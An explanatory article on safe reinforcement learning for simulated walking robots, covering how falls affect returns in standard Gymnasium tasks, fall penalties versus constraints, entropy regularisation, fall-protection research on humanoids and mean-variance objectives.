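# Return variance and catastrophic falls in safe reinforcement learning for simulated robots

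## How a fall enters a simulated robot's score

Safe reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error and must avoid accidents during or after learning. Simulated walking robots are among its most common test subjects, and their most obvious accident is a fall. Researchers usually score each trial by the total reward the robot collected, which a fall can sharply reduce. The variance of this total across trials might therefore serve as a measure of safety, since high variance may mean that the robot fell in some trials. Whether it does depends largely on how a fall affects the total, which differs between the standard tasks.

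A simulator advances the robot's motion in short time steps. At every step a controller takes in measurements, such as joint angles and the speed of the torso, and puts out motor commands. The rule that turns measurements into commands is the *policy*, in current work nearly always a neural network. The simulator then computes a number, the *reward*, from a formula that the designer of the task wrote down: so much for moving forward, a little off for effort. One trial, from the starting pose to a fall, a finish line or a time limit, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode,

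$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ this is a plain sum, which is what people usually report when they test a finished policy. Training algorithms mostly use a value slightly below 1, such as 0.99, so that near rewards count for more than distant ones.

Training means repeatedly running the policy for some episodes and adjusting the network so that commands that led to high returns become more likely. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) states the goal in its textbook form, which is to find the policy with the highest expected (that is, average) discounted return. A learner with this goal is *risk-neutral*, because the goal does not depend on how the returns scatter around their average.

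A fixed policy's returns vary between episodes because starting poses vary slightly, the ground may differ, and many policies pick their commands with some randomness. The returns from a thousand episodes of one policy form its *return distribution*. Most falls appear at the low end, called the *left tail*.

### Five standard tasks

Gymnasium, the open-source successor to OpenAI's Gym, contains the walking and running tasks that much of this research uses. In the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, a two-legged robot with four motorised joints crosses slightly uneven ground. It earns a little over 300 points for moving forward all the way to the far end, and motor torque subtracts a small amount. If the robot falls and its hull touches the ground, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. A fall therefore lowers the return through both the penalty and the forward reward the robot can no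 longer earn. A robot that falls on its first steps has a return of about −100. One that falls halfway keeps the 150 or so points from the first half and finishes near 50, and one that falls just short of the end finishes with almost 200. A slow robot that ran out of time two thirds of the way along would also score about 200, so the return alone is not always enough to tell whether a robot fell.

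The other four tasks have no penalty for falling. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is a one-legged figure that earns 1 point for every step in which it stays within a "healthy" range, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends early if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres, which usually means a fall, or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). After this *early termination*, the robot keeps the points it has earned but earns no more. A hopper moving at 2 metres per second earns about 3 points a step, or about 3,000 over the full 1,000 steps. It scores about 600 if it falls at step 200 and about 2,850 if it falls at step 950.

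Discounting shrinks the loss from a fall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward that the hopper misses after a fall, discounted to the moment of the fall, totals at most $3/(1-0.99) = 300$ points. The fall at step 200 therefore takes 2,400 points off the test score but only about 300 off the discounted return from that step, which the training algorithm tries to increase.

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* adds a second leg and keeps the same bonus of 1 point a step, but its limits are looser. The torso must stay between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. The foundation's three-dimensional Humanoid gives a bonus of 5 points a step and requires a torso height of 1.0 to 2.0 metres. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps collects about 5,000 points, and walking at 1 metre per second would add only 1,250. Staying up therefore makes up most of the humanoid's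 score, whereas speed makes up two thirds of the hopper's.

Counting early terminations as falls also overcounts falls somewhat, probably more in Hopper than in Walker2D. An episode would end if the robot jumped above an upper height limit, and an 11-degree lean ends a Hopper episode before the robot is on the floor.

The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, even if it flips onto its back. Its reward is forward speed minus effort, so a cheetah that cannot right itself presumably earns close to nothing for the rest of the episode. The reward has no term for posture, so a cheetah that slid along upside down would earn as much as one that ran at the same speed with the same effort. A wide spread of returns in this task may reflect flips or, equally, a gait that is sometimes quick and sometimes slow.

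| Task | Bonus per step for staying up | What ends the episode early | Penalty for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | none | hull touches the ground | 100 points |
| Hopper | 1 | torso below 0.7 m, or tilt above 0.2 rad | none |
| Walker2D | 1 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt above 1 rad | none |
| Humanoid | 5 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m | none |
| HalfCheetah | none | nothing | none |

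### Two walkers

The following invented example, loosely modelled on BipedalWalker, is used to compare different ways of judging a policy. One trained policy, the steady walker, falls in 1% of episodes and has a return of 280 in the rest. The other, the fast walker, falls in 5% and has a return of 300 in the rest. To keep the arithmetic short, every episode with a fall has a return of −100, as if the robot always fell on its first steps. This is harsher than the real task, in which a robot keeps the reward it earned before falling.

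The average returns are

$$0.99 \times 280 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 276.2$$

for the steady walker and

$$0.95 \times 300 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 280$$

for the fast one. When a return can take only two values, its standard deviation is the gap between them times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a fall. The steady walker has a gap of 380 and a standard deviation of about 37.8; the fast walker has a gap of 400 and a standard deviation of about 87.2.

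| | Return when upright | Falls | Return after a fall | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walker | 280 | 1% | −100 | 276.2 | 37.8 |
| Fast walker | 300 | 5% | −100 | 280 | 87.2 |

The fast walker's expected score is 3.8 points higher, so a risk-neutral learner selects it, even though it falls about 500 times in 10,000 episodes instead of 100. The score includes the full penalty for each fall, but the 20 extra points in each of the many good episodes outweigh the penalties for the additional falls.

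In this example, the policy that falls more also has the wider spread of returns because falling is the only thing that varies between episodes. Real returns also vary for other reasons.

### Variation between episodes, updates and training runs

High variance in reinforcement learning can mean any of three things, which are easily confused. The standard deviations in the table describe the variation *between episodes of one fixed policy*. This variation comes from small random differences between trials. In Hopper, for instance, the simulator shifts every starting position and velocity by a random amount of up to 0.005.

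Returns can also vary between successive training updates, because each update depends on the batch of episodes the algorithm happened to collect. Suppose one makes a hundred copies of a saved policy and updates each copy once, using fresh data each time. The updated policies will differ slightly, and the distribution of their returns is called the *post-update return distribution*. If this distribution has a long left tail, an unlucky batch can turn a policy that walks reliably into one that falls, even when the saved policy's returns hardly varied.

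Finally, one can train a new policy from scratch with different random numbers. One such *training run* may produce the steady walker, another the fast one, and a third a robot that never learns to walk. Published learning curves often show this variation as a shaded band, and a narrow band is easy to misread. If half the runs produced the steady walker and half the fast one, their average returns would be 276.2 and 280, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The band would be barely visible, even though returns vary between episodes by 38 points for one policy and 87 for the other.

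In a test of ten episodes, the fast walker has about a 60% chance of never falling ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$). A researcher who saw no falls would record an average of 300 and a standard deviation of zero, and would conclude that the walker was both faster and perfectly reliable. Even determining which walker has the higher average requires a large test. Each walker would need about 2,500 episodes for the 3.8-point difference between their averages to equal two standard errors.

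The discussion so far concerns what a policy does after training, but policies also fall during training, usually far more often, because an untrained network can barely stand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's lecture for a robotics course at Seoul National University, compares methods by the total number of safety violations during training and by the reward collected per violation. A method with few violations in training can still produce a policy that falls in 5% of episodes, and a method that falls thousands of times in training can produce one that almost never falls. Which count matters depends on where the training happens. Falls in training only use some computing time if a team trains in a simulator and puts just the finished policy on a machine, but they are real falls if the machine itself does the learning.

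### What a simulated fall stands for

When a simulated robot falls, nothing breaks, and the simulator resets it to its starting pose for the next episode. Researchers still call such falls catastrophic because the simulated robot stands in for a physical one, and recent work on humanoids gives a fairly concrete idea of what happens when physical robots fall.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, let a life-size, 42-kilogram humanoid slip, trip and lose power. Without protection, it failed after one or two dynamic falls, with cracked housings, broken circuit boards, and jammed or snapped actuators (the motor units in the joints). They then covered the vulnerable parts with pads of a material that stays soft under slow pressure and stiffens on impact. The padded robot went through more than thirty falls in a row without visible damage or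 loss of function. The median impact pressure dropped from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals, and the body area exposed to more than 10 megapascals shrank from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. Single joints dropped from one metre damaged a concrete floor when bare but left no mark when padded.

These figures are for the padding. The team also trained a policy to fall so that the padded parts land first. They reported that ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to settle on a stable solution, but training succeeded when the robot learned to imitate recorded demonstrations of safe falls.

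*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) protects the robot through its movements alone. The system runs beside the normal walking controller of a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints. A small neural network monitors the joint positions and the body's tilt and rotation for signs of a fall that the robot can no longer prevent. When it detects one, a second policy takes over and positions the body for the impact. To train both, the team simulated six kinds of failure, including pushes, slips, faulty sensors and delayed commands, and gathered 81,920 trajectories. The second policy's reward gives more weight to contact forces on fragile and expensive parts, so a force on the head or hands counts 2,000 times as much as the same force on the torso or thighs.

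With the team's preferred settings, the detector raises a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states and gives about 0.4 seconds of warning. Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective policy cut the average peak contact force from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons, or 68.3%, and the peak joint torque by 78.4%, compared with a controller that keeps trying to walk until the robot hits the ground. Contacts with the head, hands and other protected regions dropped from 99% to 0.7%. That controller is a weak baseline, and the cut in contact force is about 59% when the comparison is with simply switching the motors to damping, so that they only resist movement. The improvement over damping was smaller on the physical robot, where Meng and colleagues used motion capture and found a peak impulse of 286.1 newton-seconds against 367.1 for damping, a reduction of 22.1%.

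Shi and colleagues built a test of 162 situations in which a simulated G1, the same model of robot, is pushed or loses the use of a joint. Their policy learned to brace itself with its arms bent into a triangle. It had the lowest contact forces and kinetic energy of the four methods they compared, though its joints struck their end stops slightly harder than those of a robot that just holds its default pose. The ordinary walking policy, which was not trained for falling, produced higher contact forces than holding the pose did. In an early version, the team directly rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, and it learned to ram them straight into the ground, which would probably break a real robot's joints.

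This line of work predates the current humanoids. In *Guardians as You Fall*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) taught a four-legged robot to roll onto its back when it could no longer keep its footing, and cut its body's maximum acceleration and jerk by 20% to 73%, depending on the scenario.

These systems are meant to reduce the damage from a fall once it has become unavoidable, not to make falls rarer, which is useful to know when deciding how heavily to weigh falls against speed. They also show how loosely the simulated scores track damage. In the SafeFall simulations, the peak contact force of an unprotected fall had a mean of 4,036 newtons and a standard deviation of 2,542, so some falls hit the robot several times as hard as others. BipedalWalker subtracts 100 points for a fall regardless of its force. In Hopper, the loss depends on when the robot falls and not on how hard it lands, so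 a gentle collapse at step 50 loses far more reward than a violent crash at step 950. A return distribution can therefore indicate how often a robot falls, and sometimes how early, but it gives very little information about how severe the falls are.

### How the field sorts its methods

Most researchers start from the classification in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, which divides methods into those that change what the learner optimises and those that change how it explores. The first group includes three kinds of criteria. A worst-case criterion evaluates a policy by the worst return that could plausibly occur. Risk-sensitive criteria add a measure of risk, such as the variance, to the average return. Constrained criteria maximise the average return while keeping some other quantity within a limit. Learners in the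 second group use demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or steer away from risky states, so that they don't have to try every dangerous action themselves.

In this classification, adding a fall penalty to the reward and maximising the average return is still the ordinary risk-neutral criterion, with a different reward. Keeping the variance of the return low is a risk-sensitive criterion. So is maximising the average return over the worst few per cent of episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), although it somewhat resembles the worst-case criterion. Capping the number of falls is a constrained criterion.

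More recent teaching keeps the two main headings but reorganises the first. Oh defines the field's aim as maximising returns while satisfying constraints, and sorts the optimisation methods by whether the constraint applies to the expected amount of some unsafe event, a risk measure of that amount such as CVaR, or the probability of failure. Risk is now one way of writing a constraint, whereas García and Fernández treated it as an alternative to constraints. Oh uses risk this way because two policies can have the same average number of unsafe events even when one is much more likely to have a disastrous episode, and a limit on the average does not distinguish between them. The worst-case criterion no longer has its own heading.

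Several methods that Oh places in the exploration branch now use a *safety critic*, a learned model that estimates whether the next action is safe. If it estimates that the action is unsafe, the system draws another action or hands control to a recovery policy. This handover resembles the switch in SafeFall, except that the recovery policy takes over while the robot can still stay on its feet.

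## The case for a fall penalty and the best average return

In the two-walkers example, maximising the average return selects the policy that falls five times as often. A defender of the average would blame the reward, not the averaging. Over a hundred episodes, the fast walker collects 380 more points than the steady one and falls four more times, so choosing it means accepting one more fall for every 95 points gained. Anyone who dislikes that trade thinks a fall should reduce the return by more than it does now, and can add a penalty to make it do so.

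Suppose every fall costs a further $p$ points, on top of the return of −100 that already follows a fall. The average returns become

$$276.2 - 0.01p \quad \text{(steady)}, \qquad 280 - 0.05p \quad \text{(fast)}.$$

The steady walker has the higher average when $0.04p > 3.8$, or $p > 95$. With an extra penalty of 200, for instance, it averages 274.2 and the other averages 270.

The threshold is the difference in average return divided by the difference in fall probability, so it can be very large when two policies are almost equally safe. If the fast walker fell in only 2% of episodes, its average would be 292, and the steady walker would be the better choice only if the extra penalty exceeded 1,580. A designer who would not give up that much return to prevent one fall should then prefer the fast walker, and a risk-neutral learner will select it.

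Maximising the average also makes sense when a robot runs many times. With the original rewards, 10,000 episodes of the fast walker earn about 2,800,000 points in total, with a standard deviation of 8,720. The steady walker earns about 2,762,000, with a standard deviation of 3,780. Over that many episodes, random variation nearly cancels out, so the choice depends mainly on the average return and how heavily to penalise a fall. This argument is less convincing for someone who owns one robot that a single bad fall could destroy.

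Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) also argue in *ROSARL* that a separate cost signal for unsafe events can be as hard to design as a reward and requires a new learning objective. A penalty leaves the objective unchanged, so any standard algorithm can use it.

### When a finite penalty rules out falls

With an extra penalty of 200, the steady walker has the best average return, but it still falls in 1% of episodes. A careful walker that never falls and has a return of 250 would have a higher average than the steady walker when $0.01p > 26.2$, or $p > 2{,}620$. It remains the best of the three at every higher penalty, because the penalty never reduces its return.

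*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. It starts from a *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which a robot's torso touches the ground. The robot must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable. If it has tipped too far to get a foot underneath itself, no motor commands can save it, even though it has not hit the ground yet. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A robot that leaves the kernel will eventually fall, and SafeFall's fall detector in effect looks for the moment it leaves.

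The task that the designer really wants to solve is a constrained one: collect the highest return using only controllers that never fail when they start inside the kernel. The penalised problem drops the restriction and charges for failure instead. In discrete time, the best achievable value from a state $x$ is

$$V_p(x) = \sup_u \left[\, G(x,u) - p\,\gamma^{t_F} \right],$$

where $u$ is a controller, $G(x,u)$ is its discounted return from $x$, and $t_F$ is the step at which it fails. If it never fails, the second term is zero.

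The theorem mainly assumes that a system outside the kernel always fails within some fixed number of steps $T$. Then, for every penalty above some finite threshold $p^\star$, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe and also optimal for the constrained task, so such a penalty can replace the constraint without sacrificing safety or return.

The proof compares states inside and outside the kernel. Let $R$ be the largest reward per step available outside it. A doomed robot can collect $R$ for at most $T$ further steps before it fails and pays, so the value of any state outside the kernel is at most

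$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T}.$$

This bound decreases without limit as $p$ grows, but the value of a state inside the kernel cannot, because a safe controller is available there and incurs no penalty. At some finite $p$, every doomed state is therefore worth so much less than every viable one that no single-step reward can justify leaving the kernel. Raising the penalty further lowers only the values outside the kernel, so the best behaviour inside it does not change.

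Discounting shrinks a penalty that is $T$ steps away by the factor $\gamma^{T}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.6$, it keeps about 0.6%, and the designer has to multiply it by about 165 to compensate. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. Hopper's strict tilt limit helps bring the penalty earlier.

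*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derived a similar threshold and applied it to simulated robots that fall, including Hopper and Humanoid. For a hopper that earns between 0 and 3 points a step and always falls within ten steps of losing its balance, the formula gives a one-off penalty of about 32 points when $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty is small because it only has to outweigh what the hopper could earn during those ten steps.

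Much larger penalties can be necessary. In one example from *Safe Value Functions*, a satellite with a weak thruster must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. It earns 1 point whenever it is close to its target distance from the planet, whatever its speed. A satellite that races through this zone is already doomed, but it still collects the reward. With a penalty of 1, some doomed states had higher values than some viable ones, and correcting this required a penalty of 111. When the satellite was rewarded only for coming to rest at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. A walker rewarded for forward speed may have the same problem, since it can gain speed by toppling forwards.

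### What changes when the outcome is partly random

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same commands from the same state always lead to the same result. Standard simulated tasks such as Hopper come fairly close, since their physics adds no randomness. Random pushes or slippery patches would violate the assumption.

The necessary fall penalty is the difference in returns divided by the difference in fall probability. Randomness raises this penalty by shrinking the difference in fall probability. In a deterministic world, a controller either falls from a given state or does not, so a safe and an unsafe choice differ in fall probability by 1. The steady and careful walkers differ by only 0.01, so the necessary penalty is a hundred times the difference in their returns.

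Massiani and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their result carries over to random disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced with the smaller set of states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such state exists, because a large enough push could always topple the robot, their definition of safety no longer fits. In that case they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to make the resulting controllers worse.

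The analysis in *ROSARL* allows for randomness from the start and has a more modest aim, which is to make the probability of failure as low as possible. Its sufficient penalty has the size

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C},$$

where the bracket is the range of the ordinary rewards and $D$ is the longest expected time until an episode ends. $C$, the "controllability", is the smallest difference that the choice between two policies can make to the chance of ending safely. The less the robot's choices matter, the larger the penalty has to be, just as with the walkers. The formula is hard to use directly, because $C$ is zero as soon as two different policies are equally safe, and among all the ways of walking there are probably many such pairs. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values that the learner has estimated so far.

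Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random dynamics, but it does not work as written. They call an action safe if its eventual risk of failure is below a limit $\ell$, and they assume that any riskier action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula gives a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^{H} > \ell$. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $\ell$, so the condition never holds with any discounting. Fixing the algebra would not be enough, because a penalty lowers the expected return in proportion to risk. Two actions just above and just below the limit therefore have almost the same expected penalty, and a small difference in reward can determine which has the higher return.

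For the same reason, a penalty is a poor way to hold the fall rate at a chosen level above zero. A designer who would accept falls in 3% of episodes could reach that rate by using each of the two walkers half the time. But maximizing average return selects the fast walker at an extra penalty of 94 and the steady walker at 96. At exactly 95, both average 275.25, and so does every mixture of them, including the one that falls 5% of the time. Massiani and colleagues make this point with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. This conclusion does not rule out methods that set the limit directly and adjust the penalty until the policy meets it.

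### Side effects of a large penalty

Massiani and colleagues suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough, rather than an enormous one, even though the threshold is hard to calculate and every penalty above it gives the same optimal policy. Their theorem describes the exact optimum, which training may never reach. They also note that their argument fails when a neural network represents the values, because the network's estimates inside and outside the kernel then affect each other.

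A large penalty can hinder exploration, which means trying new behaviour. An untrained robot is likely to fall more when it attempts a step than when it barely moves. If the penalty for falling is extremely large, the robot may learn to keep still long before it has tried enough steps to discover that walking earns more reward. Thomas and colleagues observed a milder form of this when they tested several fixed penalties. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer safety violations during training, but the robots' rewards rose more slowly. In a small grid world with a patch of lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties lengthened training and small ones led to unsafe policies.

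Estimates of future reward also become badly conditioned, so small errors in the data or the network can cause large errors in the estimates. With an extra penalty of 10,000, one additional fall in a batch of 100 episodes lowers the batch's average by at least 100 points. The learner then has to detect differences of a few points between good gaits while the averages vary by hundreds. A larger penalty also widens the spread of returns for any policy that sometimes falls.

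Finally, the robot may learn to stand still. Suppose the careful walker does not exist, and the only policy that never falls stands still and scores about 0. Standing still scores higher than the steady walker when $0.01p > 276.2$, so with any extra penalty above 27,620 the robot does not walk. This is consistent with the theorem, because standing still is then the best solution to a task that forbids every fall. A robot can also stand still because training stalled, even though a safe gait exists. In that case, a smaller penalty or better exploration might help.

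### When an early fall pays

Too small a fall penalty can make falling attractive when combined with a *living cost*, a deduction from the reward at every step that designers use to encourage speed. A robot that loses 1 point a step for 1,000 steps finishes with −1,000, while one that falls immediately and receives a penalty of 100 finishes with about −100. Falling immediately is the better policy until the robot has learned to gain more reward than it loses.

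The smallest example in *ROSARL* has four states in a row. Every move loses 1 point, the unsafe state is one move from the start, and the goal is two moves away in the other direction. If entering the unsafe state loses no more than any other move, the best policy is to go straight there. The goal becomes the better destination only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2. If the last move towards the goal sometimes fails, reaching the goal takes more moves on average, so the penalty has to be larger. Massiani and colleagues found the same effect with their satellite. When they deducted points for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136.

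The bonus for staying up in Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid avoids this problem, but its size matters too. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step on a version of Walker2D and leaves the bonus out of the test scores. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the algorithm had too much trouble discovering a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

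The bonus is not always essential. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), two algorithms learned to move in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid without any bonus during training when each episode ended at a fall. Neither succeeded when episodes continued after a fall. Early termination removes all later reward and keeps the learner from spending training time on the ground, so it may partly replace a penalty, with fewer of the side effects.

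### Rewarding varied actions

A policy that is optimal for the penalised problem may stay at the edge of the viability kernel, where a small disturbance could push it out, because the theorem requires only that it never cross. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a common addition to the reward provides a margin. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and $\ln n$ if it picks among $n$ actions with equal probability. *Entropy regularisation* adds the policy's entropy to the objective at every step, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ called the temperature. In the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm, the main purpose of this term is to encourage exploration.

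The entropy term also keeps the robot away from danger when combined with a ban on failure. Suppose the robot can move in four directions on a grid but must not enter a cliff. In an open cell, all four moves are safe and the entropy can reach $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Next to the cliff, only three are safe and the limit is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. This lower limit reduces the value of moves that lead to the cliff's edge, and in turn the value of the cells before them. The effect weakens with distance. In the team's grid world, policies trained at higher temperatures took longer routes farther from the cliff.

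With entropy regularisation, however, a penalty is no longer exactly equivalent to a constraint. An entropy-regularised policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's estimated value including future entropy and $\alpha$ is the temperature. A finite penalty lowers $q$ for an unsafe action but leaves its probability above zero. If the unsafe action's $q$ is $10\alpha$ lower than the best action's, its probability is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty can push this probability below any chosen level above zero. The penalty required rises with the temperature, so any fixed penalty is too small once the temperature is high enough.

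When the fall penalty is above a finite threshold, the policy's *mode*, which takes the most probable action in every state, is safe and exactly matches the mode of the policy that solves the constrained problem. This is useful because engineers often switch off the randomness after training and deploy the mode. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, so it does not strictly apply to a walking robot.

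The team therefore tested the idea by training policies without disturbances at ten temperatures, with 25 training runs for each, and then adding random noise to the commands given by each trained policy's mode. In the first test, a pendulum started upright, and the reward rose as it leaned closer to 40 degrees, an angle it could not hold safely. Tipping to 90 degrees counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. With noise of up to half the maximum command, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, those trained at 0.2 in 96%, and those trained at 0.3 or above in at least 99.5%.

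The second test used Hopper with an added penalty for leaving the healthy range. The penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in its list of settings. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure. Noise of 1.0 is as large as the strongest command.

| Temperature in training | No noise | Noise up to 0.5 | Noise up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 67% | 9% |
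| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The improvement is large but uneven. With noise of up to 0.5, the standard deviation between training runs was 35 percentage points at a temperature of 0.1 and 19 points at 0.8. The robots did worse at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0.4. Without noise, they failed more often at the highest temperature than at 0.8, which Massiani and colleagues attribute to training runs that settled on poor solutions.

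The success rates also count robots that no longer do the task. Returns fell as the temperature rose, partly because the robots hopped more slowly. In some high-temperature runs, the robot stood still, collected the bonus for staying healthy, and still counted as a success. The team kept Hopper's penalty fixed, so they measured the effect of the entropy term with a penalty present, but not how much the penalty itself contributed.

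## The case for keeping the return variance low

A fall penalty widens the spread of returns, so one way to try to prevent falls is to keep that spread small. If a walker's returns vary mainly because it falls, a walker with a good average return and little variance cannot fall often. How well this works depends on how much of the variance comes from falls.

### How a large penalty makes falls dominate

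Let $p$ be the probability that an episode includes a fall. Returns have mean $\mu_u$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$ in upright episodes, and mean $\mu_f$ and variance $\sigma_f^2$ in episodes with a fall. The gap between the two means is $\Delta = \mu_u - \mu_f$. The overall mean is $\mu = \mu_u - p\Delta$, which is $p\Delta$ below the mean for upright episodes and $(1-p)\Delta$ above the mean for episodes with a fall.

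Any episode's distance from $\mu$ is its distance from its own group's average plus that group's distance from $\mu$. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations within each group do. The distances of the two groups from $\mu$ contribute

$$(1-p)(p\Delta)^2 + p\big((1-p)\Delta\big)^2 = p(1-p)\Delta^2,$$

and the whole variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = (1-p)\,\sigma_u^2 + p\,\sigma_f^2 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 .$$

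The first two terms are the return variance within upright episodes and within episodes with a fall, each weighted by how often such episodes occur. An extra fall penalty leaves both unchanged but widens the gap $\Delta$, and the last term grows with $\Delta^2$.

In the two-walkers example, the last term is the whole variance, which is 1,430 for the steady walker and 7,600 for the fast one. To make the fast walker more realistic, suppose that its returns have a standard deviation of 20 when it stays upright. It still falls in 5% of episodes, but at random points along the course, with returns in those episodes spread evenly between −100 and 200.

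| Extra fall penalty | Gap between the averages | Standard deviation of the return | Share of the variance from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 61 | 80% |
| 200 | 450 | 102 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 274 | 99% |

With the penalty of 1,000, a standard deviation of 20 would mean that falls could occur in only about 0.03% of episodes. But the formula also gives a variance near zero when a robot collapses on its first step in every episode ($p = 1$), so low variance is only desirable alongside a high average return.

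### What a low variance guarantees

Cantelli's inequality makes the connection between variance and bad outcomes precise without any assumption about the shape of the return distribution. If the return has average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for every $k > 0$

$$P(G \le \mu - k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The proof is short. For any $t \ge 0$, an episode at least $k\sigma$ below the average has $(\mu - G + t)^2 \ge (k\sigma + t)^2$. The average of the left-hand side over all episodes is $\sigma^2 + t^2$, so the share of such episodes is at most $(\sigma^2+t^2)/(k\sigma+t)^2$. Choosing $t = \sigma/k$ gives the bound.

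For the fast walker, a return of −100 is 380 points, or 4.36 standard deviations, below the average. The bound is $1/(1+19) = 5\%$, which is exactly how often the walker falls. For the steady walker, the same return is 9.95 standard deviations below the average, and the bound of $1/(1+99) = 1\%$ is again exact. The bound is exact whenever a return can take only two values, because the lower value, which has probability $p$, lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations below the average, and putting that into the bound gives back $p$. Two-valued returns are the worst case that the inequality allows for.

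A low variance therefore limits how often returns far below the average can occur, whatever causes them. When the variance is high, such returns may or may not occur, since a robot that never fell but walked at very different speeds could have the same variance as the fast walker.

The guarantee also requires very low variance when falls must be rare. To ensure that a policy with the steady walker's average returns −100 or less in at most 0.1% of episodes, the standard deviation must be below about 12 points. A policy whose gait varies slightly in speed could exceed that without ever falling.

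The inequality holds for the true variance, not for an estimate from a small batch that happened to contain no falls.

### The mean-variance objective

The usual way to ask for a high average and a low variance together is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = E[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of average return one unit of variance is worth. As *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts, the idea comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed it in 1952 for choosing investment portfolios. A variant maximises the average while keeping the variance below a limit.

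The fast walker's average return is 3.8 points higher than the steady walker's, but its variance is 6,170 higher, so the steady walker scores better whenever the variance weight $\lambda$ is above $3.8/6{,}170 \approx 0.0006$. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the steady walker scores 274.8 and the fast one 272.4.

When falls are rare and account for most of the variance, the variance term is roughly $\lambda p\Delta^2$, so it has almost the same effect as an extra penalty of $\lambda\Delta^2$ per fall. For the fast walker at $\lambda = 0.001$, this is about 160 points. The main advantage over a hand-set penalty is that the designer does not have to define a fall or set a penalty for it, because the term applies to anything that greatly reduces the reward, although the designer still has to choose $\lambda$.

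Because variance squares each deviation from the mean return, it penalizes early falls disproportionately in tasks such as Hopper, where the loss from a fall depends on when it happens. For a hopper that nearly always scores about 3,000, a fall at step 200 loses 2,400 points, and at $\lambda = 0.001$ the variance term adds a penalty of about 5,800. A fall at step 950 loses 150 points and adds a penalty of only about 22, so late falls hardly affect the objective.

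### Estimating the gradient

A *policy gradient* method runs a batch of episodes and moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the objective. For each episode, let $\omega$ be the sum over its steps of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the robot's state and $a_t$ its command. Moving $\theta$ a small step along $\omega$ makes the episode's commands more probable. The gradient of the average return is $E[G\,\omega]$, where $G$ is the episode's return.

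Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, write the gradient of the mean-variance objective as

$$\nabla J = E[G\,\omega] - \lambda\big(E[G^2\omega] - 2\,E[G]\,E[G\,\omega]\big).$$

The last term multiplies two averages. If a learner estimates both from the same episodes, their errors are correlated and the product is biased, although the bias shrinks as the batch grows. The standard fix is *double sampling*, which estimates each average from separate episodes. Some researchers have argued that this requires a simulator that can draw two different next states from the same state. Luo and colleagues reply that running several episodes and splitting the batch in half is enough.

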